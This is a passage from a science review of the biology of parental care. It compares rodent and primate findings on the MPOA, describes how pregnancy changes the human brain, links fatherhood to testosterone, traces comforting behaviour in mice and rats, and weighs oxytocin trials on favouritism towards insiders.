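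All these marmosets were siblings, because operating on a parent could have endangered the whole family. The experiments also affected every type of neuron in the area. The laboratory had tried a genetic method that silences cells in mice, but it had too little effect in marmosets. The only evidence pointing to a particular cell type comes from comparing two animals. About 29% of the calcitonin receptor neurons contained c-Fos in a marmoset that had just cared for an infant, compared with 4% in one that had not.

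### How pregnancy changes the human brain

Researchers can't ethically damage or silence a human parent's MPOA, so the human evidence comes mainly from brain scans and hormone samples. Hoekzema, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the effects of pregnancy on resting state brain activity*, scanned 40 women before and after their first pregnancy, and 40 women who did not become pregnant. The mothers lost grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies. The losses overlapped most with regions used to think about other people's minds. Among 28 mothers scanned again a year after birth, much of the loss remained, although some areas, especially around the hippocampus, had partly recovered.

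An earlier study by the same group found a similar pattern in 25 new mothers. The changes were so consistent that a computer program identified every woman who had been pregnant between scans. The changes were still present two years after birth.

Before-and-after scans cannot show what happens during pregnancy. Pritschet, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroanatomical changes observed over the course of a human pregnancy*, therefore scanned one 38-year-old woman 26 times, from three weeks before conception to two years after birth. As pregnancy advanced, grey matter shrank in 80% of the 400 cortical regions measured. On average, the cortex changed nearly three times as much as it ordinarily varied in eight comparison subjects. Measures of white matter, which connects the brain's regions, rose during pregnancy but had returned to normal by the first scan after birth. This may explain why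 Hoekzema and colleagues found no change in white matter.

*Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* (Feller, McGinity and Cafferty, 2025) describes a larger 2025 study that followed 127 pregnant women, 20 women whose female partners were pregnant, and 32 other women. Only the pregnant women lost grey matter during the pregnancy, and they partly regained it after birth, so pregnancy is a more likely cause than the experience of becoming a parent.

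Hormones probably contribute to the changes. Hoekzema and colleagues found that the changes were related to oestradiol in the last third of pregnancy, but not to stress or sleep. In the woman Pritschet and colleagues studied, grey matter fell as oestradiol rose more than 3,000-fold. However, in one person, anything that increases steadily through pregnancy would show a similar relationship with grey matter.

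A loss of grey matter does not necessarily mean a loss of neurons. Pritschet and colleagues note that the body retains water during pregnancy, which might compress brain tissue. But some changes lasted two years, so they suspect that connections between neurons, or the cells that support neurons, had also changed. In mice, pregnancy adds connections to galanin neurons in the MPOA. No one knows whether a similar process underlies the grey matter loss seen in human scans.

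### Do these changes make a mother more attached?

Hoekzema and colleagues found that the brain changes were related to nesting behaviour and to mothers' bonds with their infants. In an earlier study, they also found that changes in grey matter predicted attachment. These findings fit the idea that pregnancy prepares the brain for care, but later results are less consistent.

*Maternal brain alterations based on neurotransmitter and hormone receptor distributions* (2026) followed mothers for six months after birth. At 12 weeks, mothers who reported higher-quality attachment had more grey matter in several areas on the right side of the brain. At 24 weeks, less hostility towards the infant was associated with less grey matter in the left hippocampus and amygdala, so the direction of the relationship depended on the region and the timing. *Time-sensitive changes in the maternal brain and their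 influence on mother-child attachment* (2024) reports that an earlier study by its own researchers found no significant link between attachment and grey matter at childbirth.

These studies may have measured different stages of one process. But researchers who compare many brain regions with several questionnaire scores at several times will also find some relationships by chance. The evidence that pregnancy changes the human brain is much stronger than the evidence that any particular change improves care.

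### Reward responses to one's own infant

Strathearn and colleagues (2008) scanned 28 first-time mothers while they looked at photographs of their own infant and an unfamiliar one. Their own infant's face produced more activity in reward-related regions, most of all when the infant was smiling. According to *Do Pregnancy-Induced Brain Changes Reverse?*, a study of mothers six years after birth, reward regions, especially the nucleus accumbens, also responded to a mother's own child in other scans.

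Fathers also respond differently to their own infants than to unfamiliar ones. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes greater activity in response to their own infants in several regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which also affects how female mice learn to retrieve pups. In two other regions, the precuneus and posterior cingulate, the response was stronger in fathers who reported a closer bond with their child and weaker in those who reported more parenting stress.

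These results fit the rodent evidence that young are rewarding to their caregivers. But parents also know their own infant's face better than a stranger's, and familiarity alone can change brain responses. When fathers looked at photographs of their infant and their partner, only the precuneus responded differently. Much of the response may therefore be to a loved or familiar person rather than specifically to an infant.

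The scans also do not measure how hard a parent would work to be with a child, which the bar-pressing tests did measure in rats. Activity in the human accumbens is weaker evidence of motivation because the region responds to many other things that matter to a person.

### Fathers and testosterone

Gettler and colleagues (2011) followed 624 young men in the Philippines for about four and a half years. In men who became fathers with a partner, morning testosterone fell by a median of 26% and evening testosterone by 34%, more than in single men without children. Men with higher testosterone at the start were more likely to become fathers, so the link between fatherhood and low testosterone is not simply due to men with low testosterone becoming fathers more often.

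Fathers' testosterone may depend on how much contact they have with their children. In *Does Cosleeping Contribute to Lower Testosterone Levels in Fathers?*, Gettler, McKenna and colleagues (2012) studied 362 men from the same area and found lower evening testosterone in fathers who slept on the same surface as their children. But 92% of the fathers slept this way, so the comparison group was small.

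Other studies have given mixed results. Feller and colleagues cite research in which Filipino men who were more involved in childcare had higher testosterone, except for men with a genetic tendency towards high levels of the testosterone receptor. The review *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period* describes a study in which the left caudate, a region involved in reward and action, responded more strongly to videos of their infant in fathers who had higher testosterone after interacting with the infant.

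A meta-analysis by Meijer and colleagues found a small association between lower testosterone and better parenting. *Testosterone Levels, Challenging Parenting Behavior, and Protective Parenting Behavior* (2026) found a similar link with sensitive parenting in first-time fathers, but its design could not show whether low testosterone makes fathers more sensitive or caring for an infant lowers testosterone. Fatherhood may well lower testosterone on average, but a man's testosterone level only weakly predicts how well he will care for a child.

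### Care without pregnancy

Fathers' brains may change as well. *The paternal brain* (2026) found that fathers' grey matter decreased over the 24 weeks after childbirth, mostly in the first six. The early study of 25 mothers also scanned first-time fathers and found no comparable change in them. The later study could have detected smaller or briefer changes because it began at childbirth, while the early study compared scans from before conception and after birth.

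Abraham and colleagues (2014) tried to separate the effects of a parent's sex from those of the caregiving role. They scanned 89 first-time parents as they watched videos of parents with infants. Some were heterosexual couples in which the mother was the main caregiver, and the others were gay fathers who were the main caregivers themselves. *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role*, which reviews the study, reports two main comparisons:

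- **Amygdala.** The gay fathers' response was as strong as that of the mothers.
- **Superior temporal sulcus.** The gay fathers' response was as strong as that of the heterosexual fathers. This region helps people to interpret others' behaviour.

Fathers who spent more time caring directly for their infant had a stronger functional connection between the two regions. Biological and adoptive gay fathers did not differ in behaviour, oxytocin or brain activity.

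These results support the idea that experience can prepare an adult for care without pregnancy, as repeated contact with pups does in virgin rodents, but they do not show that experience alone produces the change. Men who become primary caregivers have usually chosen the role, and adoptive parents may have wanted a child for years. Such men might already have responded strongly to infants before they became fathers, and a single scan cannot show whether they did.

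Older marmoset siblings provide clearer evidence that a primate can give substantial care without having been pregnant. Siblings of both sexes regularly carried infants. Inexperienced siblings took longer than parents to retrieve an infant in the first week of testing, but soon became as fast. Some of this improvement probably came from practice at getting the infant out of the basket.

### What scans and blood samples miss

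A typical functional brain scan measures changes in blood oxygen in cubes of brain two or three millimetres wide, each containing many thousands of neurons. A human scan could easily blend signals from the MPOA's caregiving cells with those from the attack cells of the neighbouring BNST. It also cannot show which genes the active cells express, or whether they excite or inhibit their targets.

Structural scans have a similar problem. In the woman Pritschet and colleagues followed, the volume of the ventral diencephalon was more closely related to the week of pregnancy than that of any other subcortical area. This measure includes the hypothalamus, but also the red nucleus, which is involved in movement, and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which processes vision. A change in the MPOA could have contributed to the result, but so could a change in any other part.

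Blood samples are also a poor guide to oxytocin in the brain, because the brain's release need not match the level in the blood. In a breastfeeding mother, a high reading may mainly reflect the release of milk. In trials of intranasal oxytocin, it is similarly uncertain how much of the dose reaches the brain.

Fluid from around the brain and spinal cord gives a closer measure, although collecting it is invasive. *Challenges to the Pair Bond* used this method in a monogamous monkey species and found that, when males were reunited with their partner, those that had fathered young with her had less oxytocin in the fluid than those that had not. Fatherhood therefore does not raise oxytocin in every situation. The fluid contains oxytocin from many parts of the brain, so measuring it cannot show how much reaches the MPOA.

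### Culture and deliberate choice

Equally motivated parents can provide different amounts of care in different families. In the marmoset tests, most mothers picked infants up quickly and rarely rejected them when no other carrier was available, while fathers varied more. Yet mothers and fathers carried infants about equally in the family cage. When a family had three or four older siblings, the parents carried infants less, but the infants were carried just as much overall.

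Human childcare arrangements vary far more, and customs and laws influence them. The fathers in the Philippines slept beside their children because that was the local custom, and this contact may have affected their hormones. *The Role of Paternal Involvement on Behavioral Sensitive Responses and Neurobiological Activations*, a systematic review, argues that some apparent differences between mothers and fathers may reflect social and cultural factors. Same-sex couples could help test this because they tend to divide childcare more equally, as *An exploratory fMRI study on the association of parental involvement in childcare* (2025) points out.

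People can also decide to care for a child they have not met. An adoptive parent may spend months preparing a home and filling in forms, without pregnancy hormones or any contact with the child. Parents can get up at night out of duty when they don't want to. In brain scans of fathers, holding back a response to an infant's cries is linked to more activity in prefrontal regions that regulate behaviour, which may reflect this kind of control. The rodent experiments explain little about such commitments, which depend on language, long-term planning and ideas about what a parent owes a child.

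### Which rodent findings carry over?

| Finding in rodents | Status in primates | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The MPOA supports infant care | Shown in primates | Damage and temporary silencing in marmoset siblings |
| Amylin in the MPOA promotes care | Shown in primates, on limited evidence | Infusions in six marmoset siblings |
| Pregnancy hormones change the brain | Consistent with human data | Repeated scans and hormone samples |
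| Infants activate reward pathways | Consistent with human data | Parents' responses to their own infants |
| Experience prepares adults that have not been pregnant | Consistent with human data | Studies of fathers and adoptive parents |
| Galanin neurons organise care | Unknown | No cell-specific test |
| Care and attack cells inhibit each other | Unknown | No cell-specific test |
| Oxytocin in the brain helps to start care | Unknown | No clear effect in four marmosets; indirect measures in humans |

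The MPOA is important for care in every mammal tested so far, and the calcitonin receptor neurons occupy a similar area in mice and marmosets, so it is reasonable to expect some of the unknown mechanisms to exist in humans. But the region could contain different cell types in different species, or connect them differently. Genetic tools that work reliably in the marmoset MPOA would let researchers test for these differences directly.

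## Does the circuit extend to adults, strangers and other species?

Mammals help adults as well as infants. Primates lick and clean each other's wounds, and mice groom companions that have just been stressed. De Waal (2008) argues in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* that the ability behind this help first evolved in parental care. Parents that noticed their offspring's distress, and felt some of it themselves, probably raised more young than indifferent parents did. Once animals could respond to their offspring's distress in this way, they could respond to distressed adults too.

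As supporting evidence, de Waal points out that mammals keep their distress calls into adulthood, which suggests that the calls still bring some benefit. He also notes that male macaques injured while trying to join a new group often return to their old group for a while, where others are more likely to clean their wounds.

Parental care alone does not seem to be enough to produce consolation. An uninvolved chimpanzee will often put an arm around the loser of a fight, but researchers who looked for the same behaviour in monkeys did not find it, even though monkeys are attentive mothers. To account for the difference, de Waal suggests that some animals can also assess another's situation and work out what is upsetting it.

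### Comforting stressed adults

Fangmiao Sun and colleagues tested the link between parenting and helping in mice in a 2026 *Nature* study. They measured allogrooming, in which one animal grooms another. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* reports that mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. General sociability did not explain the link.

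When mice met a stressed adult, some neurons in the MPOA became active. To find out whether parenting uses the same neurons, the researchers labelled cells that were active during one behaviour and tested whether the other depended on them. Silencing neurons that had been active with pups made the mice groom stressed adults less, and neurons that had been active while mice comforted adults were needed for grooming pups. A pathway from the MPOA to the VTA influenced both behaviours, and both triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

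This is good evidence that parenting and comforting share some neurons. But according to the study's abstract, the two groups of MPOA cells overlap only partially, so the summary in Neuroscience News' *Brain's Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers* overstates the overlap by referring to "the same brain circuits".

The shared neurons might also have more to do with grooming than with care. Mice groomed in both situations, and some MPOA cells are closely linked to pup grooming. But the involvement of the VTA and dopamine suggests that motivation is shared too. A stronger test would use help that looks nothing like infant care, such as opening a door for a trapped companion. Shared neurons in living mice also can't show which behaviour evolved first.

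### Strangers and cagemates

UCLA Health calls the stressed adults "companions" but doesn't specify whether they were cagemates or strangers. Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026) compared the two in *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*. They confined a mouse in a small ventilated tube for 30 minutes, then put it in another mouse's home cage for 15 minutes. Seven mice met a cagemate and eleven met a stranger.

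All 18 groomed the stressed partner for longer than they had groomed an unstressed one the day before. They groomed stressed strangers about as much as stressed cagemates, although the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest preference.

However, the strangers may have smelled much like littermates, because all the mice came from one inbred strain, C57BL/6J, whose members are almost genetically identical. The unstressed partner also always came first in the tests.

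It is still unclear how a mouse detects that another is stressed. Stressed mice groom themselves more, but this signal was not necessary, because 14 of the 18 observer mice started grooming their partner before it had groomed itself.

### A route through the amygdala

*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied mice caring for cagemates in pain. The researchers injected melittin, the main pain-causing peptide in bee venom, into the back of a mouse's neck, where it could not lick itself, and then returned the mouse to a cagemate it had lived with for more than three weeks. The cagemate groomed the injured mouse and licked the injection site. Adding a local anaesthetic to the injection reduced this care, so the cagemate was probably responding to signs of pain rather than to the smell of the venom.

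The researchers traced a pathway with three stages:

1. Neurons in the PVN release vasopressin in the central amygdala.
2. Vasopressin excites amygdala neurons that carry one of its receptors, V1a.
3. These neurons send signals to the VTA.

Killing or silencing the amygdala neurons reduced grooming. Activating them with light made mice groom cagemates whether or not the cagemates were in pain, but the mice licked the injection site only when the cagemate was injured. When no other mouse was present, the light made them lick at empty space. The neurons therefore influence the movements of care as well as the motivation for it.

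Mice in this experiment may have groomed their cagemates partly to relieve their own stress. Those that could see and smell a cagemate in pain, but not touch it, had more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood than those that could groom it. A drug that blocks a receptor for corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH) made observers groom less. Similarly, a female mouse may fetch a crying pup partly to stop an unpleasant sound.

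The pathway does not include the MPOA, but like the one in Fangmiao Sun's study, it reaches the VTA. Comforting an adult may therefore draw on at least two systems that lead to the same source of reward. Geng and colleagues used males in most experiments and tested care only towards cagemates, so the amygdala's role in helping strangers is unknown.

Mice did not need oxytocin to groom cagemates in pain. Those born without it groomed normally, and blocking its receptor in the central amygdala had no effect, whereas blocking the vasopressin receptor reduced grooming. Oxytocin seems to matter in other settings. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that prairie voles need it to console stressed cagemates, and the preprint *An oxytocin-gated circuit from the hypothalamus silences olfactory tubercle neurons* links it to the grooming of anaesthetised mice. The chemical that promotes helping may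 depend on the species and on what is wrong with the other animal.

### Rats that free a trapped companion

Grooming takes little effort and comes naturally to a mouse. Hazani, Breton and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, studied a less familiar kind of help. They put one rat in a clear plastic restrainer whose door opened only from outside and carried 50 grams of weights. A second rat, given no training, had 40 minutes a day for 12 days to work out how to release it. The researchers counted a rat as an opener if it opened the door on at least two of the last three days.

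According to the abstract, about 30% of rats did not open the door. That matches a small experiment in which 4 of 13 rats were non-openers. In the main experiment, with 32 pairs of cagemates, 18 rats (56%) were non-openers. The two experiments used different strains, which could explain the difference. Few rats in the main experiment fell between the two groups. Openers freed their cagemate on about ten days out of twelve, and non-openers almost never did.

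Rats that opened the restrainer had spent more time interacting with their cagemate before the tests began. At first, openers and non-openers spent similar amounts of time near the restrainer, so the non-openers were not ignoring the trapped rat. Some may have wanted to help but not worked out how to open the door.

In openers, the gene for the oxytocin receptor was 2.6 times as active in the nucleus accumbens. The researchers took these samples after the tests, so the difference could be a result of helping rather than a cause. They therefore silenced oxytocin neurons in the PVN of six rats and gave six others an inactive injection. The trapped rats in this experiment were unfamiliar but of the same strain. Two of the six treated rats became openers, compared with four of the six controls.

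The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few rats, a significant result was very unlikely. Even if none of the treated rats had opened the door, the comparison with four of six controls would have narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06 by Fisher's exact test). The result suggests that some rats can help with less oxytocin, but it does not rule out a large effect of the treatment on helping. The same treatment clearly reduced ordinary social contact.

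These experiments did not test whether freeing a companion depends on the MPOA. The orbitofrontal cortex contributed more than any other region to the difference in brain activity between openers and non-openers. This region also affects how quickly virgin female mice learn to retrieve pups, so freeing a companion may overlap with parenting partly in how animals learn what to do.

### Rescuing another female's pups

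Virgin mice that retrieve pups are already caring for young that are not theirs, but in an ordinary cage this demands very little of them. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, put a shallow pool between the nest and three pups. Mice dislike water, and they avoided the pool more as the water got deeper. The researchers tested ten mothers and ten virgin females with an empty pool, then 3 mm of water, then 20 mm.

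At 20 mm, the virgins scored significantly higher than the mothers on a scale from no response to full parenting, although the researchers had expected the mothers to do better. Six virgins and five mothers brought at least one pup back to the nest, so the difference in rescues was small. Mothers also avoided the water more when there were no pups on the other side, so their lower scores may reflect a stronger dislike of water rather than less interest in the pups. On a raised maze, by contrast, virgins retrieve pups less than mothers do. Retrieval seems to depend as much on the kind of danger as on the strength of the motivation to care.

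The pups were unrelated to the virgin females but were not strangers, because each virgin had lived with the mother since before the birth. The virgins were also chosen partly because they had already shown that they would care for pups. The experiment therefore shows that females already willing to care for pups made sacrifices for a housemate's young.

Prokofeva and colleagues then put pups in plastic tubes with paper lids and trained virgin females to free them. Afterwards they compared c-Fos in four that opened both tubes and three that opened neither. Part of the preoptic area was more active in the rescuers, as were regions that other researchers have linked to helping adults, such as the anterior cingulate cortex. However, they had counted the left and right halves of each brain as separate samples, and when they corrected for this, the preoptic result was no longer significant. The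 study is therefore weak evidence that rescuing pups and helping adults use the same regions.

### Infant features and care for pets

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features of infants, such as a large head, big eyes and round cheeks, trigger care in human adults. He called these features the baby schema. Many young animals and some adult animals share them, which could explain why people feel protective towards a puppy. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* cites evidence that people are more inclined to notice and help babies and young children than more mature people, and that this bias extends to adults with infant-like looks.

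But people can feel the same concern without seeing an infant-like face. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) describes an experiment in which undergraduate women read an article about a student volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. The article was the same for everyone, except that Kayla was a student, a child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women then rated the sympathy and compassion they felt, from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme).

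| Who Kayla was | Average concern |
|---|---|
| 20-year-old student | 4.25 |
| 3-year-old child | 5.42 |
| 5-year-old dog | 5.22 |
| 4-month-old puppy | 4.84 |

The women rated the student as most like themselves but felt significantly less concern for her than for the other three. Batson concludes that people feel concern for strangers who resemble their offspring, rather than those who resemble themselves. He thinks this concern most likely evolved from parental nurturance.

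The ratings fit the baby schema less well, because the puppy scored slightly below the adult dog. If youthful features were decisive, it should have scored higher. The women were also responding to words, so their concern depended on what they already knew about children and dogs. Batson groups both dogs with the child because he thinks parental nurturance can extend to pets. But the women might equally have thought that a dog or a child is less able than a student to cope with a broken leg. The experiment measured what they reported feeling, not whether they would help.

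Some animals also respond to distress in people. De Waal describes a study in which family members pretended to cry, sob or choke at home. Pet dogs and cats reacted in some of the same ways as one-year-old children, for example by putting their heads in the person's lap. The pets may have been upset and seeking comfort themselves. De Waal makes a similar point about infant rhesus monkeys, which pile onto a screaming infant, apparently to calm themselves.

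### How the target of care moves

An animal's care could extend to a new recipient in three ways. Natural selection could have favoured helping that recipient in particular. The triggers for care could be so broad that the new recipient sets them off by accident. Or the animal could learn to care about the recipient.

Loose triggers are probably enough to explain why mouse mothers care for other females' pups, since they rarely find such pups in their nests. Ewes' choosiness suggests that the trigger can become narrower when mistakes are common and harmful.

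A mouse is less likely to mistake a stressed adult for a pup, because the adult does not smell like one and the MPOA's galanin neurons respond very little to ordinary adults. Comforting also does some good, as Lee and colleagues found that stressed females that had spent 15 minutes with a companion were less anxious afterwards than those left alone. Selection could have favoured such help among animals that live together, which would fit the additional pathway through the amygdala.

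Experience affects this help too, but not in the way it affects pup retrieval. In *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (Sun, Hong and Wu, 2026), comforting a stressed partner once did not make male mice groom the next one more. We would expect some increase if dopamine released during comforting taught mice to repeat it, although one session may be too little practice. The researchers take the result as a sign that comforting is largely innate.

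Males that a partner had groomed after a stressful experience later groomed other stressed males more, whether or not those males had helped them. Being groomed had no such effect on females, which groomed each other much less to begin with.

Mice also need company while they are young. Lee and colleagues isolated mice at different ages, then tested whether they would groom a stressed mouse and whether they behaved differently towards stressed and unstressed ones:

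| Time spent alone | Told stressed mice from unstressed | Groomed stressed mice |
|---|---|---|
| From weaning to adulthood | No | No |
| Two weeks after weaning, then two months with others | Impaired | Impaired |
| Two weeks in adulthood | Yes | Impaired |

Mice seem to need early social contact to recognise when another mouse is stressed, but they may not need to learn how to comfort it.

In a comment on Batson's essay, de Waal agrees that parental care is a plausible origin of care for others, but argues that extending it to unrelated adults must have brought some evolutionary advantage of its own. Batson replies that the extension could have happened without one, as long as there was no strong selection against it. He adds that early humans often shared childcare, which would already have widened the range of children they cared for.

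For pets, Batson's weaker condition seems to be enough. People who nurse a sick dog give up some time and money, but rarely enough to affect how many of their children survive. People can care for other species because they recognise need in many forms, including written descriptions. This depends heavily on learning, and no experiment has yet shown whether the MPOA contributes to it.

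## Does oxytocin favour insiders over outsiders?

People can feel concern for a stranger's child or an injured dog, but parental care can also be very selective. A ewe lets only her own lamb suckle and pushes other lambs away. Oxytocin helps ewes start caring for a lamb, and it also makes nursing mice more likely to attack intruders. Some psychologists think it has a similar double effect on people, making them more generous to their own group and more willing to fight for it. Their evidence comes mostly from trials in which volunteers take oxytocin or a placebo as a nasal spray and then play games for money.

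### How a ewe bonds with one lamb

A ewe learns the smell of her lamb in the first hours after birth, when labour has just raised the oxytocin in her brain. Leng and colleagues describe an experiment in which infusing 5 to 20 micrograms of oxytocin into the brains of non-pregnant, oestrogen-treated ewes led them to accept a lamb. The dose was high, as in the 1979 experiment on rats.

The experiment explains acceptance better than rejection. Rats also release oxytocin when they give birth, yet a rat mother will gather any neglected pup into her nest. Something else must make ewes selective, most likely their memory of the lamb's smell. Oxytocin may contribute to this memory, since some evidence suggests it helps sheep remember individuals. Oxytocin could make a ewe willing to bond with the lamb in front of her, and her memory of that lamb could then determine which lambs she later turns away.

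Female prairie voles show a similar preference for one partner. Infusing 1.5 nanograms of oxytocin into their brains over three hours helped them form this preference without mating. Researchers measured the preference by letting each female choose between her partner and a stranger. She might have spent more time with her partner because she liked him more or because she liked the stranger less, and researchers can't tell which from this test. Many of the human experiments have the same problem.

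### Mothers that attack intruders

A nursing rat attacks an intruder's neck and back, pushes it aside with her flank, or stands upright and holds it down with her front legs. Triki, Daughters and De Dreu (2022) report in *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* that rats without oxytocin, or given a drug that blocks it, do not attack intruders.

Two recent mouse studies help explain why this aggression appears after birth. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied a pathway from the posterior amygdala to the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region involved in aggression. According to Paper Talk's *The Neural Circuitry of Maternal Aggression*, a podcast episode about the study, the pathway's neurons become more excitable during lactation, and oxytocin increases their activity further. When the researchers removed the pups, the mothers' oxytocin fell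 and they soon became less aggressive. Restoring oxytocin, or stimulating the pathway with light, made them aggressive again.

Oxytocin seems to adjust how strongly an existing attack circuit responds when pups are present, so a mother stops taking risks to defend them once she has lost her litter.

The other study, *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit*, examined neurons in the ventral premammillary nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus. These neurons help drive fighting between males but are quiet in females that have not had pups. Stockholm University's *Activation of “silent” nerve cells explains aggressiveness in mouse mothers* (2025) reports that they become active in mothers, that both oxytocin and prolactin excite them, and that mothers stopped attacking intruders when the researchers silenced the neurons.

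Virgin female mice can learn to care for pups without becoming hostile to intruders, and repeated encounters do not seem to change this. Abellán-Álvaro, Martínez-García and colleagues (*Inhibition of the medial amygdala disrupts escalated aggression in lactating female mice*, 2022) tested mothers and the virgins that lived with them from the fourth to the sixth day after birth. The mothers attacked male intruders more with repeated testing, but the virgins never became aggressive.

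Oxytocin does not always increase aggression either. *Endogenous oxytocin and intermale interactions after oxytocin administrations in Norway rats* (Shikhevich, Kozhemyakina and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments on male rats from two lines, one bred to be aggressive towards humans and the other to be tame. Nasal oxytocin made the aggressive line attack other males less, but in the tame line it had no effect or increased aggression.

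### Caring more about insiders or less about outsiders?

A mother mouse that attacks an intruder may be protecting her pups without any lasting dislike of strangers. To describe this difference, Triki and colleagues use two quantities: αI for an individual's concern for insiders and αO for its concern for outsiders. Each can range from −1 to 1. A simple formula shows how they might affect a choice:

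*U* = own payoff + αI × insiders' gain + αO × outsiders' gain

*U* is the value of an option to the person choosing, and a loss counts as a negative gain. A positive αO means the person wants outsiders to do well, zero means the person is indifferent to them, and a negative αO means the person would give something up to see them lose.

Suppose someone can give either 5 units to an insider or 10 units to an outsider, and loses nothing by giving. If αI is 0.4 and αO is 0.2, the two options tie, because 0.4 × 5 and 0.2 × 10 both equal 2. If αI rises to 0.6, the gift to the insider is worth 3, so the outsider misses out on 10 units even though the person cares about outsiders as much as before.

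Greater concern for insiders can even lead a person to harm outsiders. Suppose an action would help an insider by 5 units and harm an outsider by 10. With the original values, *U* is 2 − 2, or 0. With αI at 0.6, *U* is 3 − 2, or 1, so the person goes ahead even though they still wish the outsider well.

To detect hostility, an experiment needs an option that hurts outsiders without helping insiders. The table shows the value of paying 1 unit to take 10 from an outsider:

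| Concern for outsiders (αO) | Calculation | Would the person pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 − 2 = −3 | No |
| 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | No |
| −0.2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Yes |

The value of αI makes no difference here, because no insider gains or loses.

Triki and colleagues argue that oxytocin mainly raises αI. They add that whether an individual joins a conflict also depends on how threatening the other group seems and how much reputation the individual expects to gain. They think oxytocin can increase both the response to threats and conformity to the group. They call this combination "tend and defend" because it favours caring for and protecting the group over exploiting outsiders.

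Some of their animal evidence fits this account well. Wild meerkats given oxytocin spent more than twice as long on guard, which helps the group but puts the guard at a disadvantage. Male mice without the oxytocin receptor attacked intruders of their own strain more than normal males did, so oxytocin may usually restrain attacks on familiar kinds of mice.

But marmosets given their own species' form of oxytocin became less generous to strangers, which suggests a fall in αO, although other explanations are possible. Wild chimpanzees have more oxytocin in their urine before and after hostile encounters with other groups. This is only a correlation, and the excitement of preparing for a fight might raise oxytocin even if the hormone has no effect on the fight.

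### The first human trials

The idea that oxytocin makes people favour insiders over outsiders comes largely from three experiments by De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (*The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans*, 2010). All the volunteers were men, and neither they nor the experimenters knew who had received oxytocin. Each man joined a group of three and made confidential decisions that affected his own earnings, his group's and a competing group's (Medical Xpress, *The mama bear effect*, 2010).

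Oxytocin increased the men's trust and cooperation within their group. It also increased defensive aggression, meaning competition against a group that might harm theirs, but not offensive aggression. The effect did not depend on how cooperative a man naturally was.

Triki and colleagues describe a version of the game that separates αI from αO quite well. Each player could put money into two pools. Both pools benefited his own group equally, but the second also took money from the other group. Oxytocin increased contributions to the first pool and did not change contributions to the second.

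The choice between the pools depends only on αO, because insiders gain the same from either. A player who cared nothing for outsiders would have had no reason to prefer either pool. The extra money went to the harmless pool, which suggests the men on oxytocin were at least slightly unwilling to hurt the rival group for no benefit.

In 2011, De Dreu and colleagues published a second set of experiments, which examined attitudes instead of money. Dutch men took oxytocin or a placebo and then judged Dutch, German and Arab people. Triki and colleagues report that oxytocin increased the men's liking for other Dutch people but did not change their liking for outsiders such as Germans. The 2011 paper also described a tendency for oxytocin to increase derogation of outsiders, though this effect was weaker.

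Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs objected in a critique the same year that a man who warms to his compatriots need not become colder to anyone else, so a larger gap between the two groups is not evidence of hostility. Since De Dreu co-wrote the 2022 review, which attributes the bias to liking for insiders, the two sides now seem to agree on this point.

### Protecting vulnerable teammates

In the 2010 games, a threat to a man's group also threatened his own earnings, so he might have been defending himself. De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012), in *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members*, designed a game to separate protecting oneself from protecting one's group. They analysed results from 102 men, who took 24 international units (IU) of oxytocin or a placebo. About 40 minutes later, each man learned that he would represent a group of three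 against a representative of another group.

Both representatives chose at the same time whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, everyone received 7 units, and if neither did, everyone received 6. If only one cooperated, the other side received 8, while the cooperator received 1 or 5, depending on the version of the game. His two teammates also received 1 or 5, but the researchers varied their payoff independently of his, so a man could be safe while his teammates were vulnerable, or the reverse.

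Each man made five choices without learning what his opponent had done. Men whose own payoff was vulnerable often refused to cooperate, whether or not they had taken oxytocin. Among men whose own payoff was safe, those on oxytocin refused more often when their teammates were vulnerable than when their teammates were safe, while those on the placebo showed no such difference.

The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.016) and accounted for about 6% of the variation that the other factors in the experiment left unexplained (partial η² = 0.06). Men on oxytocin also scored higher on a measure of wanting to look after their group (3.8 compared with 3.0).

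Oxytocin did not change what the men expected of their opponents. When their teammates were vulnerable, men on oxytocin refused to cooperate in an average of 0.78 more of the five choices than they expected their opponent to. De Dreu and colleagues warn that such excessive defence could provoke the other group and create the threat it was meant to prevent.

They conclude that the men wanted to protect their teammates. But the game was symmetrical, so making a man's teammates more vulnerable also made the opposing team more vulnerable to him. On average, the men expected their opponent to refuse about 57% of the time. If they were right, refusing to cooperate would have had these effects:

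| Vulnerability of teammates on both sides | Average gain to each of his teammates | Average loss to each opposing teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| High | 3.3 | 3.7 |

A man who cared more about his teammates would refuse more often when vulnerability was high, but so would a man who wanted to hurt the other side. The choices alone therefore cannot show whether αI rose or αO fell. The men's reported motives support a rise in αI, since those who reported a stronger wish to defend their group refused more often (r = 0.43), but the researchers measured this motive in only 72 of the men.

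The sample was also small for such a complicated comparison, with 102 men divided among eight combinations of treatment and vulnerability, or about 13 in each.

### Coordinated attacks

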